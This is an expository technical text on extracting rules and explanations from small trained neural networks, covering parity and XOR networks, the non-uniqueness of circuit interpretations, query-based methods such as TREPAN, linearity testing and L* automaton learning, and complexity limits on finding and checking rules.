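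The training data can also affect which solution a network learns. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes a version of XOR, studied by Jarvis and colleagues in 2025, in which a further input also separates the two answers by an adjustable amount. When the separation is very small, the network learns a solution with four effective units, each tuned to one of the four input patterns. When it is large enough, a simpler solution with two effective units, which uses only the further input, is faster to learn. A researcher would not find XOR in the hidden layer of a network that had learned this simpler solution, even though all its answers were correct.

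Special training can also produce cleanly separated parts. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained a recurrent network with two hidden units to add binary numbers one digit at a time. Each digit of the sum is the parity of three bits: one digit from each number and the carry. The next carry is 1 when at least two of those bits are 1. Anselmi reports that ordinary training on such tasks usually gives only approximate solutions. With a modified error function, the error suddenly dropped to zero, even when the network was trained on only the 16 sums of two numbers from 0 to 3.

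After that drop, the hidden activations stayed in separate regions with a gap between them. Anselmi proved that adders of this kind add numbers of any length without error. Activation polarisation was also meant to create such gaps, but González and colleagues applied it to networks that had to learn parity from the final answer alone, while Anselmi's network received the correct digit at every step.

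### Counting and pairing

With four bits, the solutions become different enough to need separate explanations. One correct explanation is that the network counts the 1s, using four intermediate concepts that run from "at least one bit is 1" to "all four bits are 1".

Another is that it works in pairs, as the hand-built network does, and combines the XOR of bits 1 and 2 with the XOR of bits 3 and 4. The two accounts agree on all 16 inputs but group them differently on the way to the answer:

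| Input | Number of 1s | XOR of bits 1 and 2 | XOR of bits 3 and 4 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1010 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A counting network has identical hidden activations for 1100 and 1010, because both contain two 1s. Those activations therefore cannot encode the XOR of bits 1 and 2, which is 0 for 1100 and 1 for 1010. In a pairing network, the XORs of the two pairs are the same for 0000 and 1100, so at that stage the network no longer encodes the number of 1s. Both networks give the same answers, but their hidden activations distinguish them.

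Both accounts also come in several versions. Four bits can be paired in three ways, each of which gives a correct pairing network. A counting network can count the bits that match any fixed pattern, because changing one bit always changes the number of matches by one. The XOR networks whose output depended on the difference between the bits were counting matches to 01 or 10.

The accounts also differ in length. Written as flat rules, the four counting concepts take 15 rules with 32 conditions, and two more rules combine them. The pairing account takes six rules with 12 conditions in total. Substitution turns both accounts into the same eight flat rules, because parity has only one correct flat rule set.

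Non-uniqueness therefore cannot explain the wrong answers in the 2017 experiment, because a method that followed either account correctly would have produced the right rules. If anything, having several correct accounts should make it easier to find one. Non-uniqueness is a problem for someone who wants the intermediate concepts as well as the final rules, and hopes those concepts show how the network really works.

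### How many explanations fit one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count the explanations that fit a single trained network. They worked in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe the algorithm inside a network and identify the units that carry it out. They trained a network to compute XOR and studied it in two ways. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

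The first approach starts with the network. Méloux and colleagues listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with everything else removed, and counted it as a circuit if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every assignment of logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its units' activations.

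The second approach starts with an algorithm. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and are at most three operations deep. Méloux and colleagues picked two and searched for groups of hidden units that might compute their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the formula, made the corresponding change to the hidden activations, and checked whether the network's output changed as the formula's did. In the four-bit pairing network, for instance, changing the activations for "the XOR of bits 1 and 2" from 1 to 0 should change an even answer to an odd one.

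| What Méloux and colleagues counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| Consistent assignments of logic gates per subnetwork, on average | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a subnetwork and an assignment | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between hidden units and the steps of two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect matches in the same network, so the tests could not show which formula the network was using, or where.

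Some of this excess probably comes from units with intermediate activations. A unit that adds two bits can count as OR or AND, depending on the cut-off. Each such choice multiplies the number of assignments for the whole circuit. Polarising the units would remove many of these choices, though Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

A wrong explanation can also fit XOR unusually easily, because XOR has only four input combinations. An explanation of an eight-bit network would have to fit 256. But larger networks also have more candidate explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of matches for given formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none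 had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of possible explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network that computes more gates to use its units more efficiently. If spare capacity is what allows multiple explanations, pruning should also reduce their number. The 2017 parity network had far more connections than it needed.

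They also looked at a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Long before this, Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev reported in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data* that networks with the same starting architecture often gave different rules after training and pruning. They did not consider this a defect, because a person could combine several of the competing rule sets into a better one.

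That attitude makes sense when the rules are meant to describe the data, because an expert on the subject can judge which set is more useful, and it matters little how any particular network reached its answers. It is less convincing when the rules are meant to explain the network, because at most some of the competing accounts describe what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar defence, that an explanation only has to be good enough for some purpose, such as predicting the network's answers or changing them. They cite a dispute that was partly about what an explanation is for. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that a popular way of testing explanations can activate pathways that are normally inactive in the network. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still made it possible to predict and control the network.

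Anyone who wants a single explanation needs a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, and question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more unit. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also suggest checking each explanation against several criteria. They accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable, just as two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

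Theiss and colleagues partly answer this question. They study changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every possible input, such as duplicating a hidden unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies. Such changes can make the hidden activity of two equivalent networks look almost unrelated. But under certain conditions, the equivalent networks with the smallest weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer.

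This removes the variation that comes from redundant units, but it does not settle whether a network uses counting or pairing. Theiss and colleagues' result applies to networks that give the same output on all inputs, including fractions between 0 and 1, while a truth table specifies the output only where every input is 0 or 1. Two of the XOR networks can match on all four rows and still differ at an input such as (0.5, 0.8), in which case they count as networks for different functions under the theorem.

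### A trained network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to find out how large a trained network can be before people can no longer explain it completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has mostly studied the ones that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. This task is not a Boolean function, but the networks are about as small as those in the parity experiments. The 2017 parity network had 323 parameters, including biases.

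ARC's standard requires more than a correct set of rules. An explanation must let someone deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. For a full understanding, the explanation must also be short, meaning that it relies on no more surprising facts about the weights than training can have put there. Checking every case separately therefore does not count, except in the very smallest networks.

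ARC met this standard for a network with 10 parameters and believes that it more or less did so for one with 32. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, with 16 hidden units that read ten numbers one at a time, and it gives the right position 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could explain 5 of the 16 units:

- Unit 2 keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one.
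- Unit 4 holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum, if it does.
- Units 1, 6 and 7 compare the most recent number with the largest so far. For units 1 and 6, that maximum leaves out one particular earlier number.

Leaving a number out makes sense in this task because the second-largest number becomes the largest once the maximum is removed. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units. The network leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and is 99 per cent accurate.

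The trained network only partly follows this plan. Most of its other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built version. ARC's descriptions of the five units are also only approximate, with larger errors for more complicated units. ARC could not deduce the network's accuracy from what it knew. It would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

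As with eight-bit parity, people could design a network with separate parts for the task, but the trained network only partly resembles that design. Running the parity network on all 256 inputs establishes its accuracy with certainty, whereas a network that takes arbitrary numbers can't be tested on every input. But even exhaustive testing doesn't show how the parity network's hidden units divide the computation.

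Readers of ARC's post have since made some progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader describes four of the units in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. A formula using these quantities explains 99.2 per cent of the variation in the units' activity, but the reader only partly understood how the weights produce that activity. Another reader in the same discussion switched off units one at a time, and almost every removal made the network much less accurate. The network also seemed to represent its answer differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

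## Whether the extractor may question the network

A network produces an output for every input, even when its hidden units are hard to describe. In the 2017 tests with part of the truth table, the parity network had learned all 256 outputs, but the extraction method received only about 26, 64 or 128 of them and could not query the network for the rest.

González set this limit because the experiment tested whether a method could find patterns in the hidden layers that were not already evident from the available rows. An extractor that could query the network on the withheld rows would have passed without examining the hidden layers. This reason does not apply to someone who only wants to know what a network computes, but there are other arguments for caution about queries.

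### The case for restricting queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) recast rule extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network. They extended the idea in TREPAN, the tree-growing method with M-of-N tests. An ordinary decision tree runs short of examples as it grows. TREPAN queries the network to make up the shortage, so it considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test.

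Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a similar tree learner that uses M-of-N tests but makes no queries. The figures are accuracies on test examples:

| Task | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% |
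| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

TREPAN did best of the three tree learners on every task, and its advantage was statistically significant on every task except the promoters. ID2-of-3 also uses M-of-N tests, so those tests alone cannot explain the advantage. But TREPAN also replaces the training examples' labels with the network's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the queries.

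The inputs that TREPAN generates can be unrealistic. It draws each feature's value at random according to how common that value is in the training data, but independently of the other features. With medical records, it could generate a pregnant man. The network was never trained on such a patient, so its answer may not be informative about real patients.

Milaré, Carvalho and Monard (2001), in *Extracting rules from neural networks using symbolic algorithms*, compared several variants of TREPAN. According to González's summary, the best variant made no additional queries, and the one that did performed worse than the rule learners C4.5 and CN2. Milaré and colleagues therefore warned against using generated examples that might not occur naturally. González points out that this contradicts the results for STARE, a method from 2000 that also queries the network on generated inputs but often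 produced more accurate rules than C4.5.

Large input spaces also make querying difficult. Mereani and Howe (2019), in *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, trained networks to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. One network used 34 yes-or-no features, such as whether a script contains the word "alert". Those features have about 17 billion combinations, and the training set had 19,122 scripts. Mereani and Howe could not query every combination, and when they filled in features at random, inputs with a default value dominated the sample. They then started their queries from real training scripts.

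### When every input is legitimate

None of these objections applies to the 2017 parity network. It had trained on every possible input, and running it 256 times takes very little computing.

However, being able to query the network would not have been enough to make the method work, because an extractor also needs a good way of using the answers. When González extracted rules from the complete table, DeepRED had every input, every answer and every hidden activation, which is all that unlimited queries could have provided. Most runs still failed, and C4.5 on its own cannot even start a tree. Yet listing the 128 inputs for which the network returns 1 would have given a perfect rule set.

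### Nine queries

Suppose the extractor knows that the network computes the parity of some of its eight bits, or the negation of such a parity. Nine queries then identify the function: the input with no 1s, and the eight inputs with a single 1. The answer for the all-zero input shows whether the function is negated. After that, a bit counts towards the parity exactly when turning it on changes the answer. For a network that computes the negated parity of bits 2, 5 and 7, the queries would give:

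| Query | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | 1 | The parity is negated |
| 10000000 | 1 | Bit 1 does not count |
| 01000000 | 0 | Bit 2 counts |
| 00100000 | 1 | Bit 3 does not count |
| 00010000 | 1 | Bit 4 does not count |
| 00001000 | 0 | Bit 5 counts |
| 00000100 | 1 | Bit 6 does not count |
| 00000010 | 0 | Bit 7 counts |
| 00000001 | 1 | Bit 8 does not count |

No method can identify the function with fewer than nine yes-or-no queries in every case. Eight bits have 256 subsets, and each subset gives a parity function and its negation, so there are 512 possible functions. No query is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates, and it takes nine halvings to reduce 512 to one.

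Querying the network modestly reduces the number of examples needed for Gaussian elimination, which requires only a few more than nine random ones. The reduction is much larger for a method like MACCHIATO, which relies on pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. With 30 bits, 31 queries provide such a pair for every bit and replace tens of thousands of random examples.

All this depends on the function being a parity. If the network computed the OR of the eight bits, it would return 0 for the all-zero input and 1 for each input with a single 1. Eight-bit parity gives the same nine answers, yet the two functions agree on only 129 of the 256 inputs. The extractor therefore has to test whether the function is a parity.

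### Testing whether the function is a parity

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a suitable test around 1990. It uses a property that only parities have. Take two inputs, x and y, and combine them bit by bit with XOR to make a third. If f is a parity, then

f(x XOR y) = f(x) XOR f(y),

because any bit that is 1 in both x and y adds two to the combined count of 1s, which leaves its parity unchanged. Conversely, a function with this property for every x and y must be a parity. Any input is the XOR of inputs with a single 1, so the answers for those inputs determine all the others.

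Each round of the test picks x and y at random, queries the network on x, y and x XOR y, and checks the equation. If the network returns 1 for the all-zero input, the extractor reverses all its answers first, so that a negated parity passes too. Here is one round for parity and for OR:

| | Input | Parity | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10110010 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 01100111 | 1 | 1 |
| x XOR y | 11010101 | 1 | 1 |
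| f(x) XOR f(y) | | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows match for parity, so it passes, but they differ for OR, so it fails. OR passes a round only if x is all zeros, y is all zeros, or x and y are equal, so it fails about 98.8 per cent of random rounds.

Functions that are closer to a parity are harder to catch, but there is a guarantee. If f differs from every parity on at least a share ε of the inputs, each round fails with a probability of at least ε. To see why, let c be the correlation between f and a particular parity (agreements minus disagreements, as a share of all inputs). The probability of passing a round works out as

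½ + ½ × (the sum of c³ over all the parities).

The squares of these correlations add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes cannot exceed the largest c. The parity closest to f disagrees with f on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, so its correlation with f is at most 1 − 2ε. The probability of passing is therefore at most ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε.

For example, a function that differs from every parity on at least a tenth of the inputs passes each round with a probability of at most 0.9. The probability that it passes 44 rounds in a row is therefore at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097. Those rounds take 132 queries. On eight bits that is more than half the truth table, so one might as well query all 256 rows. But the number of rounds does not depend on the number of bits. With 40 bits, the test still takes 132 queries and identifying the parity takes 41, for a total of 173, while the full truth table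 has about 1.1 trillion rows.

Passing the test shows only that the function is probably close to a parity. If a network computed eight-bit parity correctly on every row except one, and that row was not the all-zero one, only about 1.2 per cent of rounds would fail. Proving that no row is wrong requires checking the whole truth table or analysing the weights.

The nine queries can also give a wrong rule if the network makes occasional errors. The pruned parity network was allowed two wrong rows. If one of them had been 00001000, the extractor would have left bit 5 out of the rule, which would then have been right on only half of the inputs. A safer method is to query several random inputs, each with bit 5 off and then on, and take the majority verdict. Two wrong rows can change the result for at most 4 of the 256 possible starting inputs.

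An extractor that chooses its inputs can easily learn a parity from any network that disagrees with that parity on fewer than a quarter of the inputs, while learning a parity from random examples is believed to be hard when some of the answers are wrong.

### Exact extraction from small networks

An extractor that assumes nothing about the function can tabulate its output for every input. Mereani and Howe did this for a second network, which used the 16 most informative features and had ten hidden units. They ran the network on all 65,536 combinations of features, and it classified 41,549 as malicious and 23,987 as harmless. A program for simplifying Boolean expressions then reduced the harmless rows to 2,560 rules, with everything else counting as malicious. These rules give the same output as the network on every input, though Mereani and Howe doubt whether people can understand thousands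 of rules.

They could only approximate the 34-feature network. For each combination of values of the top 16 features, they inserted the values into 1,024 training scripts, ran the network on the results, and recorded its most common output. This produced 2,488 rules and took more than five days. The rules were right on 99.90 per cent of the test scripts, compared with 99.88 per cent for the network.

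The approximation worked because a few features carried most of the information. The top four alone gave three rules with 98.95 per cent accuracy. Tabulating parity, by contrast, gives a perfect result only when the table covers every relevant bit. Leaving out even one makes the result useless, because both outputs are then equally common in every row and there is no majority to record.

Another approach compiles the network into an ordered decision diagram without going through the inputs one by one. In the counting network, for example, each hidden unit depends only on the number of 1s in the input. A diagram for "at least 4 of 8" can therefore merge all the branches that have reached the same count, and it takes only 20 test nodes. A program then combines the hidden units' diagrams according to the output unit's weights, merging equivalent branches, and produces the 15-node diagram for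 parity.

As Mereani and Howe note, each Boolean function has only one fully reduced diagram for a given order of the bits. Someone who suspects that a network computes parity can compile the network into such a diagram and compare it with the diagram for parity. If the two are identical, the network computes parity correctly on every input.

Compilation is harder for ordinary trained networks. If a unit's weights are all different, the 256 inputs can produce 256 different totals, and few branches can merge early. Units with graded activations also output more than two values, so a separate Boolean diagram for each unit is not enough. The final diagram for parity would still be small, but the intermediate diagrams might be large.

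One solution is to design networks for exact extraction. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues use Truth Table nets, a family of deep networks first developed for formal verification. Each unit reads only a few bits, so a program can write out every unit's truth table and turn the tables into exact rules.

González suggests something similar for ordinary networks. The training examples would determine which cut-offs matter in each layer, and the extractor would then try every combination of the previous layer's units being above or below their cut-offs. This would give C4.5 complete tables for the hidden units, even if it had only part of the table for the whole network.

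However, it would bring back the problem of unnatural inputs, even though every string of bits is a legitimate input. The eight hidden units of a counting network have 256 on-off combinations, but only nine occur, one for each possible number of 1s. For example, the unit for "at least five bits are 1" cannot be on while the unit for "at least four bits are 1" is off. A rule that described the next layer's behaviour for the other combinations would be longer but no more accurate. González recognises this danger and proposes using only combinations that plausible inputs can produce.

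### Learning an automaton by querying

Some networks read their input one bit at a time. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol, and it can process strings of any length. The natural description of such a network is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For parity, two states are enough: "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 switches it. On the string 10110, the automaton does this:

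| Bit read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | Odd |
| 0 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Even | Odd |
| 0 | Odd | Odd |

It ends in "odd", which is correct because the string contains three 1s. The same two states would work for a string of a thousand bits.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns automata from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the answer for one string. An equivalence query tests a complete automaton and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. For parity, L* begins with three membership queries: the empty string (answer 0), "0" (0) and "1" (1). Since "1" has a different answer from the empty string, it must lead to a new state. L* then queries "10" (1) and "11" (0) to find where that state leads, and proposes the two-state automaton.

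These five answers also fit the function "exactly one bit is 1". If the network computed that function, an equivalence query could return the counterexample 111, for which the proposed automaton gives 1 and the network gives 0. L* would then add a state. Counterexamples thus correct the extractor when it has drawn the wrong conclusion from a few answers, as it could from nine answers with OR.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to trained recurrent networks. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are difficult because no one can test infinitely many strings. Weiss et al. approximate them by grouping the network's internal states into regions, starting with a single region, and treating these as the states of a second automaton. They look for strings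 on which the two automata disagree, and run the network to see which is right. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, they divide one of its regions.

The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, standard test languages made up of strings of 0s and 1s, in under two seconds each from networks with two layers of 100 hidden values. The fifth grammar is closely related to parity because it contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An automaton for it must track two parities at once, which takes four states. In 54 further experiments on random automata, the method reached exactly the right language 36 times within 30 seconds.

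Queries also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But after almost three minutes, the method proposed a 134-state automaton to describe the network, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues explain that L* tolerates no noise, so a network that has not quite learned its language leads to a large automaton and a timeout.

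Even when the search ends normally, the automaton is not guaranteed to match the network. In one of the 54 experiments, the search stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that fitted the network poorly.

The two-state description does not apply to the 2017 parity network, which receives all eight bits at once instead of repeating a step for each one. Parity is easier to extract from recurrent networks because they apply the same small rule at every position.

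### How hard it is to find and check rules

*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early study of the theoretical limits on what any extractor can do with larger networks. One basic result is that finding the shortest rule set that computes the same function as a given network is NP-hard. This means no method can do it quickly for every network unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

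The proof uses the fact that any logical formula can be rewritten as a network of about the same size. If no input makes the formula true, the network always returns 0, and its shortest rule set is empty. A fast method for finding shortest rule sets would therefore determine whether a formula can ever be true, which is an NP-hard problem.

A complete truth table helps, though it may be enormous. The task is then to choose the fewest rules that together cover every row with the output 1. *Minimizing DNF Formulas* points out that a greedy covering method gives a rule set at most about log N times as long as the shortest, where N is the number of rows. Parity poses no difficulty here because it has only one correct flat rule set.

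Checking extracted rules is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". For networks of rectified linear units, deciding whether a set of such rules holds for every input is co-NP-complete. The same is true of Boolean networks, which Wurm defines as networks of on-off units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Both results hold whether the conditions are ordinary combinations of tests on single inputs or M-of-N conditions.

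"Co-NP-complete" means that a single input can prove a rule wrong, but proving it right is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Wurm also shows that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any network could satisfy a given set of rules, and co-NP-hard to decide whether the rules determine the output for every input.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of these rules can fully determine the function of a network of rectified linear units that takes any real numbers as inputs, unless the function is constant, because one can always alter the function slightly without breaking a rule. This does not affect truth tables, where 256 rules, one for each row, determine a function of eight bits.

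Turning a network into flat rules doesn't necessarily make it easier to analyse, either. Audemard and colleagues (2021) studied nine kinds of question about explaining Boolean classifiers' answers or verifying their behaviour. All nine have efficient methods for decision trees, but none does for rule sets or Boolean neural networks. However, a decision tree for parity is huge.

These worst-case results describe how the work grows with the size of the problem. They do not explain any failure on eight bits, where a rule set can be checked against the network on all 256 inputs.

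### What the answers leave out

Queries of this kind show which function a network computes, but not how its layers compute it. A counting network and a pairing network produce the same outputs for all 256 queries, so any method that uses only the outputs must describe the two networks identically.

The same applies to recurrent networks. One network might switch between two internal states, while another counts the 1s modulo four. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers, so it would return the same two-state automaton for both, with the states "even so far" and "odd so far". This description would omit the second network's extra states, although they are part of how it works.
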